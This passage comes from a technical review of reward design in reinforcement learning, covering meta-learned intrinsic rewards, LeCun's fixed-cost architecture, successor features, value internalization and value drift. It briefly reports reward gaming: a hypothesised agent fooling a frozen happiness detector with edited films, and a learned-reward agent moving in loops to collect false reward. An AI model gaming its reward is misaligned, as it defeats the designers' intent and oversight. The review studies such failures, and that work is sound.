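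A third experiment puts a dark room in the agent's path. The agent can't tell the two cells inside it apart, so its model never predicts well there. The outer loop set the weight on model error to −0.963, which penalizes error, the opposite of a curiosity reward. A small positive weight on rarely tried actions led the agent to build a model in the first place. The agent then learned to walk around the dark room and ate 895 worms per 10,000 steps, compared with 138 for an agent rewarded only for worms. The best possible route around the room gives 903.

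Their measure of model error is less affected by random outcomes, such as coin flips, than the plain prediction error in ICM, because it averages positive and negative errors before squaring them. If a model correctly gives heads a probability of 0.5, its errors are +0.5 and −0.5, which average out to about zero. The remaining error comes from a faulty model. This agent could not correct its model of the dark room, so it did better by avoiding it. An agent that could learn from its errors might do better with a positive weight on model error.

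The same weights also worked in a different environment, where a fan blows the agent away from the worm. There the agent ate 782 worms per 10,000 steps, against 806 with weights chosen for that environment and 335 with a reward only for eating worms. These environments are tiny, and the researchers picked the features that the outer loop could weight. Still, the results show how a reward for novelty can improve performance on a measure that doesn't include novelty.

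### Evolution as the outer loop

In nature the outer loop is evolution, which has no formula for fitness. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback. Each of their simulated organisms inherits two neural networks. The evaluation network uses what the organism senses to rate its situation with a number, and it stays the same for life. The action network chooses moves and learns from changes in that rating. A move that raises the rating, say from 0.2 to 0.5, becomes more likely in similar situations, and a move that lowers it becomes less likely.

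The learning signal is therefore V(s′) − V(s), which is the TD error from the corridor example with the reward and discounting removed. Here evolution supplies V, whereas the agent in the corridor learned it. Singh and colleagues therefore say that this system evolves secondary rewards, while they search for primary ones. Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

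*Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) argues that learning can only help an animal if it has an innate way to evaluate how its actions affect its reproductive success, and that this evaluation must evolve along with the behaviours it judges. *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) gives an example in which the reward didn't match reproductive success. Its agents decided for themselves when to mate and were rewarded for gaining energy. As they learned, they lost interest in mating. Evolution can't proceed without mating, so learning worked against it, even though energy seems a reasonable substitute for fitness. A separate reward for mating solved the problem.

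### Learning a reward by gradient

Trying thousands of reward functions one by one is too slow if the reward function is a neural network with many parameters. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) uses gradients instead. Its method, LIRPG, has a policy with parameters θ and an intrinsic reward function with parameters η. J_ex is the expected extrinsic return, and J_total is the expected return when the intrinsic reward, multiplied by a weight λ, is added to the extrinsic reward. The method repeats two steps.

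1. **Inner step.** The agent changes its policy to increase the total: θ′ = θ + α · dJ_total/dθ.
2. **Outer step.** The method changes the reward function to increase the extrinsic return of the updated policy: η′ = η + β · dJ_ex/dη.

Here α and β are learning rates. The internal reward can't affect the extrinsic return directly. It does so only by changing θ′, so the chain rule gives

dJ_ex/dη = (dJ_ex/dθ′) × (dθ′/dη)

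The first factor measures how a small change in the new policy affects the extrinsic return. The second measures how a small change in the reward function affects the new policy.

Suppose the agent is at cell B of the corridor, where it can go forward or step into the closet. To keep the example to one decision, we assume that going forward immediately gives an extrinsic reward of 1 and the closet gives 0. The probability of going forward is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and the internal reward for going forward is η. Both θ and η start at 0, so p starts at 0.5, and λ, α and β are all 1. We can use exact averages instead of sampling episodes.

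The total expected reward is p(1 + η), and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 + η) = 0.25. The inner step therefore raises θ to 0.25 and p to 0.562. For the outer step,

dJ_ex/dθ′ = 0.562 × 0.438 = 0.246

dθ′/dη = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

dJ_ex/dη = 0.246 × 0.25 = 0.06

The internal reward for going forward rises from 0 to 0.06. On the next inner step, p rises to 0.625, compared with 0.622 without the internal reward. If the closet gave the extrinsic reward instead, the same calculation would give −0.06, and the internal reward would discourage going forward.

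In this example, the internal reward only speeds up something the agent was already learning. It can do more when the extrinsic reward is delayed, because the agent gets an internal reward on every step. For instance, an agent could be rewarded for a good movement well before the score for it arrives.

Strictly, the outer step requires a new episode in which the agent follows the updated policy. Zheng and his colleagues instead reuse the old episode and reweight each action. In the example, a forward move counts 0.562 / 0.5 = 1.12 times as much as before.

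They tested the method on 15 Atari games, and it beat the same agent without an internal reward on all of them, by more than 10% on nine. For each game, they tried 24 combinations of settings for the new method and reported the best result, but they left the ordinary agent at its default settings. This favours the new method, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The researchers also tested LIRPG on five simulated bodies that learn to move, delivering the accumulated extrinsic reward only every 20 steps. LIRPG improved performance on four of the bodies and worsened it on the four-legged "ant". They then trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone, while the outer loop still used the extrinsic reward. This worked about as well as training on the mixture of both rewards for three of the bodies, worse for the one-legged hopper, and better for the "half-cheetah".

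Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, later ran LIRPG on standard versions of such tasks, without the delay. It didn't improve final performance, and it was sometimes unstable. They suggest it may work best when rewards are sparse. The outer step may also neglect long-term effects, since it accounts for only one policy update. A reward that makes the agent explore now would get no credit for an improvement that appears a hundred updates later.

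### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, extended the outer loop to whole lifetimes of many episodes. Each lifetime starts with a new task and a random policy, and only the reward function carries over from one lifetime to the next. The agent trains entirely on the intrinsic reward, and the outer loop adjusts the reward function to raise the total extrinsic reward over the lifetime.

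Differentiating through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so the method differentiates through only a few. A separate value function estimates how much extrinsic reward the agent will collect in the rest of its life. The reward function is a recurrent network whose input is everything that has happened in the agent's lifetime so far, so it can reward a first visit to a place differently from a tenth.

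The researchers designed four tasks, all in small grids.

| Task | What differs between lifetimes | What the agent needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | The position of an invisible goal | Search until it finds the goal, then keep returning |
| Random ABC | The rewards for objects A, B and C | Try A and C, then choose the better one |
| Key-Box | The rewards in boxes A, B and C | Fetch a key first, then do the same |
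| Non-stationary ABC | Whether A or C is good at first | Switch when the two swap values, every 250 episodes |

In Empty Rooms, the learned reward sent agents to places they had not visited, much like a novelty reward. Once an agent had found the goal, the learned reward made it return there and stop exploring. Agents with a count-based novelty reward or ICM kept exploring, which delayed them. The outer loop produced something like curiosity without a hand-written formula, because searching helped agents in these tasks. It also learned when to stop the search, since there was only ever one goal to find.

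Random ABC requires the agent to take a risk. A is worth between −1 and 1, averaging 0, and C is worth between 0 and 0.5, averaging 0.25. An agent that always chose C would average 0.25 per episode, while one that knew whether A or C was better would average about 0.40. Trying A once loses 0.25 on average but gains about 0.15 in every later episode, so the agent recovers the loss after two later episodes. In one lifetime, A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1. The internal reward led the agent to A in the first episode, to C in the second, and back to A from the third onwards. It was negative throughout for B, which is never worth more than 0.

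The agent's policy takes no input from earlier episodes, so the reward function has to carry this information across them. When the researchers removed the history from the reward function's input, performance fell sharply. In the three tasks with objects, scoring the reward function on single episodes instead of whole lifetimes also made it worse. The episode in which the agent first tries object A often looks bad on its own, so an outer loop that considers one episode at a time learns to discourage trying it.

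When A and C swapped values at regular intervals, the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap, even though the agent's choice was still correct. This made the policy more random and helped the agent adapt quickly. In Key-Box, agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward explored nearly optimally.

The researchers then swapped left with right and up with down for some agents, and gave others four extra diagonal moves. The learned reward function still trained both kinds of agent well, because it rewards changes in the agent's state, whichever action causes them. It also worked for Q-learning agents, although the outer loop had trained it only with actor-critic agents.

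The researchers compared the learned reward with two methods that transfer a policy. MAML learns initial weights that a new agent can adapt with a few updates, and RL² trains a recurrent network to act on its history of the whole lifetime. Both did poorly in Random ABC when the actions were reversed, and the researchers couldn't apply the transferred policies at all to agents with extra actions or a different learning algorithm. When nothing changed, RL² did better than the learned reward, because an agent with a ready-made policy can act well from the first episode, while an agent with only a learned reward must still learn how to move.

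Zheng and his colleagues conclude that a reward function stores "what" the agent should do and a policy stores "how". Their evidence supports this for new controls and new learners. However, the rooms and objects were of the same kinds as before, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learned reward would be useful in an unfamiliar world.

### Outer loops without a learning gradient

Zhang and colleagues connect the reward function to the policy differently, by feeding some of the reward network's weights directly into the last layer of the policy network. Changing those weights immediately changes the agent's actions, so the outer loop doesn't have to differentiate through a learning step. Their agents reached higher final scores than LIRPG or an ordinary agent on the movement tasks tested, though some learned more slowly at first.

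However, this may not show that they found better rewards. The shared weights are in effect part of the policy, and the outer loop adjusts them to increase extrinsic return, just as ordinary training adjusts a policy. In a test on the hopper, the researchers compared this direct gradient with one that also included the reward's effects on learning. The direct gradient alone worked better. A clearer test would give the finished reward function to a new agent that doesn't share any weights with it, as the 2020 lifetime experiments did.

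Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, treat the reward function as a second, outer reinforcement learning agent. Its actions are the rewards it gives to the inner agent, and its own reward depends on how well that agent does over the inner agent's lifetime. The outer agent learns by trial and error and needs no information about how the inner agent learns, so it works with any inner learner and avoids the computationally intensive derivatives in LIRPG. However, its learning signal can be noisier, because the outer agent has to learn the effect of each reward from experience.

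The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. Each new policy had only 4,000 steps of practice, or eight episodes. The outer loop trained the reward function using a detailed, hand-written reward for progress. At test time, the reward function received only the arm's state, its actions and a signal for success or failure.

Policies trained on the learned reward succeeded more often than those trained directly on the detailed reward, while policies trained on the success signal alone made little or no progress. The learned reward had the advantage of earlier training on 50 versions of the same task. It worked equally well on 50 new versions, with the button or door in a different position. In a harder test, the researchers trained it on ten types of task and tried it on five others, such as opening a drawer or pulling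 a lever. It still improved the policies, but they succeeded much less often than on the training tasks.

The same researchers tried learning an advantage function, which scores each action directly instead of giving the agent rewards to add up. It did slightly better, though the difference was statistically significant in only two comparisons. An outer loop can evidently learn other parts of the learning process too, and rewards may not always be the best part to learn.

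### Learned update rules and rewards written as code

DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, goes further and learns the whole update rule. In an ordinary actor-critic agent, a person writes the formula that turns rewards into changes in the policy and value function. In DiscoRL, a neural network takes the agent's recent outputs and rewards and produces targets for the agent's policy and predictions. Some of these predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the outer loop can find quantities other than value that are useful to predict.

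An outer loop trained this network on a population of agents that played 57 Atari games. The resulting rule outperformed existing hand-written rules on those games and also did well on benchmarks it had not trained on. This is a far larger test than the grid experiments. But the games still supplied the rewards, so DiscoRL learned only how an agent should learn from them.

Language models can also be used to search for reward functions, by writing them as computer programs. In Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, GPT-4 receives a description of a task and the code of a simulated environment. It writes several reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each one. GPT-4 then receives a summary of the results and revises the best function. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

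A language model can propose candidate reward functions for the optimal reward problem by writing them as programs. A program is easier to inspect than a neural network, and the model can use general knowledge, for example that a hand should stay close to the pen it is spinning. But each candidate still requires a full training run, and choosing among them requires a separate measure of success on the task.

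Motif, which Martin Klissarov and colleagues presented in 2023, does not use this outer loop. A language model compares pairs of descriptions of events in the computer game NetHack and chooses the better one. Motif then trains a reward function on these preferences. An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. As with the worms, the designer's measure was not the best reward, but here the better reward came from a language model trained on human writing.

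### What the outer loop takes from the designer

Except for Motif, which relies on preferences, these systems all need someone to decide what counts as success. Those that learn over lifetimes also need a set of tasks and an endpoint for each lifetime.

| Experiment | Measure | Tasks | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water (Singh and colleagues) | Steps without hunger | Food and water in random corners | 75,000 steps |
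| Empty Rooms (Zheng and colleagues) | Reaching the goal | One goal in a random place | 200 episodes |
| Robot arm (Pappalardo and colleagues) | Hand-written reward for progress | 50 versions of a task | 4,000 steps |

How long an agent lives determines which actions with delayed benefits are worthwhile. In the experiment with the boxes, no agent could eat during the first 10,000 steps. If the researchers had ended each life there, every reward function would have had a fitness of 0, and the outer loop could not have selected for opening boxes. In Random ABC, an agent that lived for only one episode should choose C and never try A.

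The learned reward function depends on what stays the same across its training tasks. In Empty Rooms, it learned to stop exploration after the first goal because there was never a second. If a designer later added a better goal in another room, this reward would discourage the agent from finding it. A hand-written novelty reward would be less efficient in the original task but more likely to lead the agent to the new goal.

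The measure has the most influence, because the outer loop keeps whatever raises it. The outer loop can select an internal reward that leads an agent to seek variety, avoid dark rooms or open empty boxes, even though the measure includes none of these, because agents with that reward scored higher. If the measure omits something the designer cares about, the outer loop does not select for it. A person who adjusts the reward after watching the agent can notice the omission, but that person's judgement then serves as the measure.

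Another outer loop could choose the measure, but that loop would need a measure of its own. Ackley and Littman used no explicit measure, but they wrote the rules of the simulated world, and those rules determined which organisms survived long enough to reproduce.

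## From hand-specified rewards to a learned value function

An outer loop needs many lifetimes to find a good reward function, but a single agent has only one and starts with the few rewards its designer wrote. It can still come to value things the designer never mentioned, as the corridor agent came to value cell B. Five proposals extend this to agents with world models, several rewards or a teacher. They differ mainly in what stays fixed while the agent learns, which largely determines whether the new values last.

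### A fixed cost and a learned critic

The most direct proposal comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that minimises a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The cost of a state has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) is a weighted sum of hard-wired terms, and the trainable critic (TC) predicts future intrinsic cost. LeCun's candidates for the hard-wired terms include overheating, low energy, the company of people, curiosity, and having an observable effect on the world. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. LeCun calls every hard-wired term intrinsic, even low energy, which is extrinsic under the definition used here.

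The agent plans in a cycle:

1. A perception module estimates the current state from the sensors.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module adds up the cost of those states.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, repeating steps 3 and 4 as often as it needs to.
6. The agent carries out the first action, stores the states and costs in memory, and starts again.

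The agent can evaluate a plan without acting, by applying the cost function to a predicted state. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes this as a difference from ordinary reinforcement learning. Because planning is slow, the agent can also train a fast policy to imitate the plans it chooses, which turns them into habits.

The critic learns by taking an earlier state and a later intrinsic cost from the memory, and adjusting its prediction of that cost to reduce the squared error. Suppose a designer gives a robot an intrinsic cost of 1 when its battery is flat and 0 otherwise. The robot has visited a distant workshop ten times, and on seven of those visits the battery was flat an hour later. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.7. From then on, any plan that ends in the workshop has an extra cost of 0.7, even if the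 world model predicts only ten minutes ahead. The robot has learned to avoid the workshop, although the designer specified a cost only for a flat battery.

In this design, the formulas in the intrinsic cost stay fixed while perception, the world model, the critic and the policy learn. LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But a separate module, the configurator, can still change its effect by setting the weights of the hard-wired terms for each task. Learning can also change its effect, because the intrinsic cost takes its input from perception. A battery gauge gives the same reading whatever the robot has learned, but a term for joy in nearby people depends on how the robot represents a smile. If that representation changes, the fixed formula can give the same smile a different cost.

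It is also unclear how to write a formula for joy. LeCun doesn't specify a method, so Byrnes guesses at one in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. People would label video frames by how happy the humans in them look, a neural network would learn to predict the labels, and the designer would freeze the network and put it inside the intrinsic cost. The agent might then find that films of happy people also score well, and it could edit films of its own until some odd texture scored higher than any real person. The critic adds a second source of error because it must estimate the cost of plans unlike anything in its memory. A planner that searches widely will tend to find the plans whose cost the critic underestimates. Freezing the intrinsic cost stops it from drifting but also preserves any mistakes in it.

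Dawid and LeCun say that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. This holds for a norm that affects the intrinsic cost. If praise lowers the cost and people praise the robot for returning tools, the critic will learn to favour returning them. A norm that nobody rewards or punishes would not change the critic.

A critic seems to need some fixed reward to start learning. Byrnes points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, would act randomly forever if its reward were always 0. The choice of fixed reward also determines how long the critic's values last. Values trained on learning progress would fade as the agent mastered its surroundings, while values trained on empowerment could persist.

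LeCun argues for the design in a position paper but does not test it. The critic is the best-established part of the design, since it plays much the same role as the value function in an ordinary actor-critic system.

### Practising several rewards until a rare one turns up

A critic can't learn from a reward that the agent never receives. *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm that must open a box and put a block inside. A force sensor in the box makes the reward easy to define, but random movements will almost never trigger the sensor.

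Their method, Scheduled Auxiliary Control (SAC-X), adds simple hand-written rewards for events such as touching something, moving an object, or bringing two objects close together in the camera image. Each reward has its own policy and its own estimate of future reward. A scheduler decides which policy controls the arm and can switch to another every 150 steps. Unlike UNREAL, SAC-X explores by acting on its extra policies.

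Every policy learns from all the experience, whichever policy was in control. The agent must therefore be able to compute every extra reward for any state and action. *What, not how* (2020), on a later robot insertion task, states the same requirement. A reward based on a touch sensor meets it easily. A curiosity reward is harder to handle, because the value stored with an old experience is out of date once the world model has improved.

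Sharing experience also lets the policies run in sequence. The "lift" policy trains on states in which the "move" policy left the arm, so it learns to continue from those states.

Some invented odds show why this helps. Suppose random movements touch the block in one episode out of ten. Each later stage (pushing the block, lifting it and dropping it in the box) has the same odds once the arm has completed the stage before. An agent that relies on chance for all four stages succeeds about once in 10,000 episodes, while one that masters each stage before looking for the next needs about ten episodes to discover each, or 40 in all, plus practice. The speedup depends on the designer choosing stages that lead towards the box.

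The scheduler can learn too. It picks a policy with probability proportional to e^(R/η), where R is the main-task reward it expects after that choice. A lower temperature η makes it favour the best option more strongly. With η = 0.1, a policy with an R of 0.2 is about 7.4 times as likely as one with an R of 0. But until the agent has received the main reward, the scheduler has no basis for preferring any policy, so learning the schedule does little to bring about the first success. Riedmiller and colleagues also tried a scheduler that always chooses at random. They argue that this is less naive than it sounds, because an episode contains several policies in a row, and a successful "move" leaves the arm close to an object that the "lift" policy can then learn to raise.

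They used the same extra rewards for stacking objects and tidying a table in simulation, and report that the method is efficient enough to learn from scratch on a real robot arm.

All the reward formulas stay fixed here, including the one for the main task, and the agent learns a policy and a value function for each. In the main task's value function, touching the block has value only because it leads to the box. That value would remain if someone deleted the extra rewards after training. This is bootstrapping from hand-specified rewards, but the agent has only learned to value steps towards a reward that its designers also wrote, and it would lose those values if they removed that reward too.

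### Scoring old policies under a new reward

An agent that has learned several policies can reuse them when the reward changes. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into features of what happens at each step, φ, and weights that say how much each feature is worth, w:

r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

For each policy, the agent learns the expected discounted sum of each feature. These sums are the policy's successor features, ψ. Each one is a general value function whose cumulant is a single feature. The policy's value under any weights is then

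Q = ψ₁w₁ + ψ₂w₂ + …

Suppose the features are food and water, and an animal knows two routes, one past berry bushes and the other along a river. When the animal is hungry, its weights are (1, 0.5), and when it is thirsty, they are (0.5, 1).

| Policy | Expected food | Expected water | Value when hungry | Value when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berry route | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 |
| River route | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

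With the new weights, the berry route is worth 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 3 and the river route 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 3.5. The river route is the better start, and the animal can work this out before taking a step while thirsty. A TD learner with a single value function would have to relearn its values over many walks.

In each state, the animal can take the action with the highest value under any of its old policies. It might go to the river first and switch to the berry route once it has drunk. Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact estimates, the resulting policy is at least as good as every old policy. If the estimates are off by up to ε, it can fall short of the best old policy by at most 2ε / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, that is a loss of up to 1, twice the difference between the two routes for a thirsty animal. The guarantee is therefore weak when the discount factor γ is high, although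 the worst case may be rare.

The agent can learn the new weights from the rewards it receives. One berry that gives a reward of 0.5 and one drink that gives a reward of 1 are enough to determine both weights. Barreto and colleagues report that their method did significantly better than the alternatives on a sequence of navigation tasks and in controlling a simulated two-joint arm.

The features and the way the environment responds to actions must stay fixed. The agent learns the policies, their successor features and the weights. It may also learn the features, but it must then keep them fixed while it reuses its old policies. If the new reward is for shade and no feature tracks shade, no choice of weights can express it. Lehnert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that successor features depend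 on both the policy and the dynamics under which the agent learned them. If a fence now blocks the way to the river, the old successor features still give the river route a score of 3.5, so the thirsty animal sets off towards the fence.

Curiosity rewards don't fit this scheme well, because no fixed features and weights can describe a reward that fades with repetition. A reward for control over particular objects is easier to include.

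Successor features let an agent act quickly when its preferences change, but they don't explain why those preferences change. In the example, the animal's body supplies the new weights by becoming thirsty. Barreto and colleagues suggest that weights can represent an agent's tastes at a given moment, and LeCun's configurator would set the weights on cost terms for a similar purpose.

### Keeping a reward after the teacher leaves

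Other people are one source of new preferences. Parents praise and scold children for things that have no reward of their own, and the children often keep doing as they were taught when nobody is watching. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built a small model of this in *Value Internalization* (2024).

Their agent moves around a grid of 25 cells with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and a "caregiver" gives a reward of 0.4 whenever the agent reaches the square. The obstacles, the square and the agent's starting position change at random. After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver leaves and the reward for reaching the square stops.

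An ordinary agent then quickly stops going to the square. With the caregiver present, a trip to a square five steps ahead yields a total reward of 0.4 − 5 × 0.045 = 0.175, ignoring discounting. Without the caregiver, the same trip yields −0.225, while turning on the spot carries no penalty, so the movement penalty trains the agent to stay where it is.

The second agent has an extra neural network, the internalised social reward (ISR) model. While the caregiver is present, this network learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the state and the action. Most steps earn no social reward, so the researchers balanced the training examples to keep the network from simply predicting 0. Once the caregiver has gone, the network's prediction takes the place of the missing reward:

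U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

R_e is the penalty for moving, R_s is the caregiver's reward, R_i is the ISR model's prediction, and P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise.

This agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed, and it could also keep learning. In another test, the caregiver trained agents in grids with one obstacle, and the agents then practised alone for 6,000 episodes in grids with five. By the end, the agent with an ISR model performed significantly better than one that stopped learning when the caregiver left. It wasn't significantly different from an agent that still received the true reward, although with ten runs of each, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

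The reward model can transfer better than the policy because it only has to recognise that the agent has reached the green square, while the policy has to find a way around every new arrangement of obstacles. Zheng and colleagues found something similar when they used a learned reward function to train agents with reversed controls.

The ISR model preserves the value because it learns only from rewards that the caregiver actually gave. If its training had continued after the caregiver left, with a target of 0 each time, its predictions would have fallen towards 0 and the behaviour would have disappeared. The agent's policy and value function continue to learn, but from a reward model that no longer changes.

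How well the value survives depends on how much the model learned before the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner found that each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the model's squared error to about a tenth. They then trained an ISR model on a twelfth of the data, which would make its error nearly 4,000 times as large if the trend held over that whole range. After the caregiver left, this agent's internal reward rose while the number of squares it reached fell. It had found places where the model wrongly predicted a reward, and it moved in loops to collect it. A false reward only slightly above 0.045 is enough to make a step forward worthwhile, and nobody was there to correct it. This is specification gaming, except that the faulty specification is the agent's own learned reward function.

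The researchers also had the caregiver reward helping. A boulder blocked a second agent's path to the square, and the caregiver rewarded the first agent when the second one arrived. The first agent learned to move the boulder and kept doing so in new grids after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a human teacher might give the reward earlier, as soon as the boulder is out of the way. The agent would then learn to value moving boulders for its own sake. A reward model can't use the timing of praise to distinguish approval of a means from approval of an end.

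They also ask when such a learner is ready for independence. They answer that it is ready once one more social reward would improve the ISR model's accuracy too little to justify the burden on the caregiver of giving it. This answer assumes that the model will get no later corrections.

There is some evidence of a similar effect in people. In an experiment described by USC Dornsife, participants began to care more about someone whose joy was linked to a reward for themselves, and the effect lasted when no rewards were involved. An ordinary learned value would also outlast its reward for a while, as the values of A and B did in the corridor, so only a longer series of unrewarded trials could show whether the participants had something more like an ISR model.

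In this design, the penalty for moving and the rule for combining rewards are fixed, and the caregiver's reward is fixed while it lasts. The agent learns a reward function from another agent and then learns its values from that function. It therefore acquires a goal that its own hard-wired reward doesn't support, though the goal is still the caregiver's. SAC-X and successor features can't produce such a goal by themselves.

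### The spider out of sight

Byrnes has proposed a way for a fixed reward to extend to things it can't detect. In *Social drives 1*, he uses the example of a large spider. Evolution could build a circuit that recognises a spider in view and punishes the sight of it. Hidden spiders are dangerous too, but evolution couldn't build a circuit that recognises the belief that a spider is under the bed, because such beliefs depend on what each person has learned.

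At first, the fear of spiders in view will spread to spiders that the person merely knows about, because the two situations have so much in common. But the fear of hidden spiders will fade if no punishment follows. Suppose the learned value V of "a spider is near but out of sight" starts at −1 and the learning rate is 0.2. Each time the person has this belief and no punishment follows, V changes by 0.2 × (0 − V), so it shrinks to 0.8 of what it was. After ten exposures it is −1 × 0.8¹⁰, or about −0.11. The person could then get rid of the fear by closing their eyes.

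Byrnes's solution is to let the generalisation happen before the reward signal. A separate learned predictor estimates, from the person's thoughts, whether the spider circuit ought to be active, and this estimate feeds into the reward. The belief in a hidden spider then causes a real punishment. He thinks human brains work this way, so people can receive rewards just by thinking. For example, someone feels pleased when they realise that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment.

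In a simple version of the predictor, the output is the sum of two weights, one for the concept "spider" and one for the place. Both weights start at 0. Whenever the person sees a spider, the fixed circuit supplies the correct answer, 1, and each weight moves by 0.2 times the error. After ten sightings in ten different places, the weight for "spider" is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Thinking of a hidden spider in a new place, whose weight is still 0, then gives a reward of about −0.89.

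However, if the predictor also trains on hidden spiders, its own weight for "spider" will shrink too, because the fixed circuit doesn't respond to them and the target is 0. To prevent this, the predictor must stop learning when the spider is hidden. The table shows the learned value of a hidden spider in each case.

| Exposures to a hidden spider | No predictor | Predictor that keeps learning | Predictor that learns only from sightings |
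|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| 5 | −0.33 | −0.69 | −0.93 |
| 10 | −0.11 | −0.35 | −0.90 |

A predictor that keeps learning delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. The predictor that learns only from sightings holds the value near −0.89 indefinitely. The ISR model lasted because it also learned only while the true reward was available.

Restricting the predictor's training in this way has a drawback. In an exchange that Byrnes reproduces under *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, someone objects that the restriction isn't selective. If a spider appears in a dark corner, the person would come to fear not only the spider but also the corner and everything else in mind at that moment.

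The objection is correct for the first sighting. In the example, "spider" and the first corner both end up with a weight of 0.2. After ten sightings in ten places, "spider" has 0.89 and no corner has more than 0.2, because the concept was present every time and each corner only once. Varied experience therefore solves much of the problem, but it doesn't help with something that was present at every sighting. If the same friend was always there, the friend and the spider would share the weight equally. To remove the friend's weight, the predictor would have to learn from occasions when the friend was there and no spider was. But a circuit that detects only visible spiders can't distinguish those occasions from ones when a spider is hidden, which the predictor must not learn from.

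Whether a machine could acquire concern for others in this way also depends on which cases its reward model trains on. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that a learned reward model may respond to another agent's pain much as it does to the agent's own, because the world model represents the two similarly. Even an agent with a purely selfish reward function could then dislike seeing others hurt. Byrnes holds that an agent will unlearn a desire that doesn't match a persistent pattern in the reward. As with the hidden spider, if the reward model keeps training on cases where others are hurt and nothing bad happens to the agent, the agent's concern should fade. If the model trains only when the agent itself is hurt, the concern could last, along with any other accidental associations.

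On Byrnes's account, the circuit that responds to visible spiders is fixed, and so are the rules that connect the predictor to the reward and determine when the predictor learns. The person learns the world model, the predictor and the values. His examples are plausible and the arithmetic supports his main point, but they support the mechanism only in principle. They don't establish that brains contain it or that it would work in a large artificial agent.

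### What stops the values from drifting?

A learned reward function risks being circular. If an agent learns its values from rewards that it learned from its earlier values, there may be nothing left outside the circle to correct it.

Consider a room in which the agent can stay forever, with γ = 0.9. A steady reward of 0.1 per step justifies a value of 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, and in general a value of V calls for a reward of 0.1V. Suppose the agent trains its reward model to return exactly that. The next update of the value gives

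0.1V + 0.9V = V

Every value therefore confirms itself. The agent will find no error whether it values the room at 10, at 0 or at −5.

One consequence is that a closed circle can maintain a value but can't create one, since a value of 0 also stays at 0. A commenter on Byrnes's *Social drives 2* makes the same point about social norms. If people punish dishonesty only because others will approve, the practice can keep itself going, but some other motive must have started it.

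The other consequence is drift. Suppose each round of learning adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Nothing reverses these errors, so they accumulate, and after 100 rounds the value is typically off by 0.05 × √100 = 0.5.

One remedy is a permanent fixed reward, as LeCun proposes. If half of the agent's reward comes from a fixed formula that returns r in this room, the update becomes

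V ← 0.5r + 0.05V + 0.9V = 0.95V + 0.5r

The only self-consistent value is now V = 10r, the value that the fixed reward alone would produce. Each round removes 5% of any error, so the errors settle at a standard deviation of about 0.16. A smaller fixed share would also work, but more slowly.

A second remedy is periodic correction. A caregiver who returned every 25 rounds and reset the value would keep the error at or below about 0.25. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their ISR model to the reward models that developers train on human ratings of a language model's answers. New ratings could correct such a model in the same way.

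The third is an outer test, like the outer loops that search for reward functions. It lets ten agents drift for 100 rounds and keeps the one whose value is closest to the target. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cultural evolution could serve as such a test for people, by favouring communities whose children internalise values with a useful degree of accuracy.

| Safeguard | Typical error in the room's value |
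|---|---|
| None | 0.5 after 100 rounds, and growing |
| Half of the reward is fixed | 0.16 |
| Correction every 25 rounds | 0.25 just before each correction |
| Best of ten agents after 100 rounds | 0.08, or 0.5 for a value the test leaves out |

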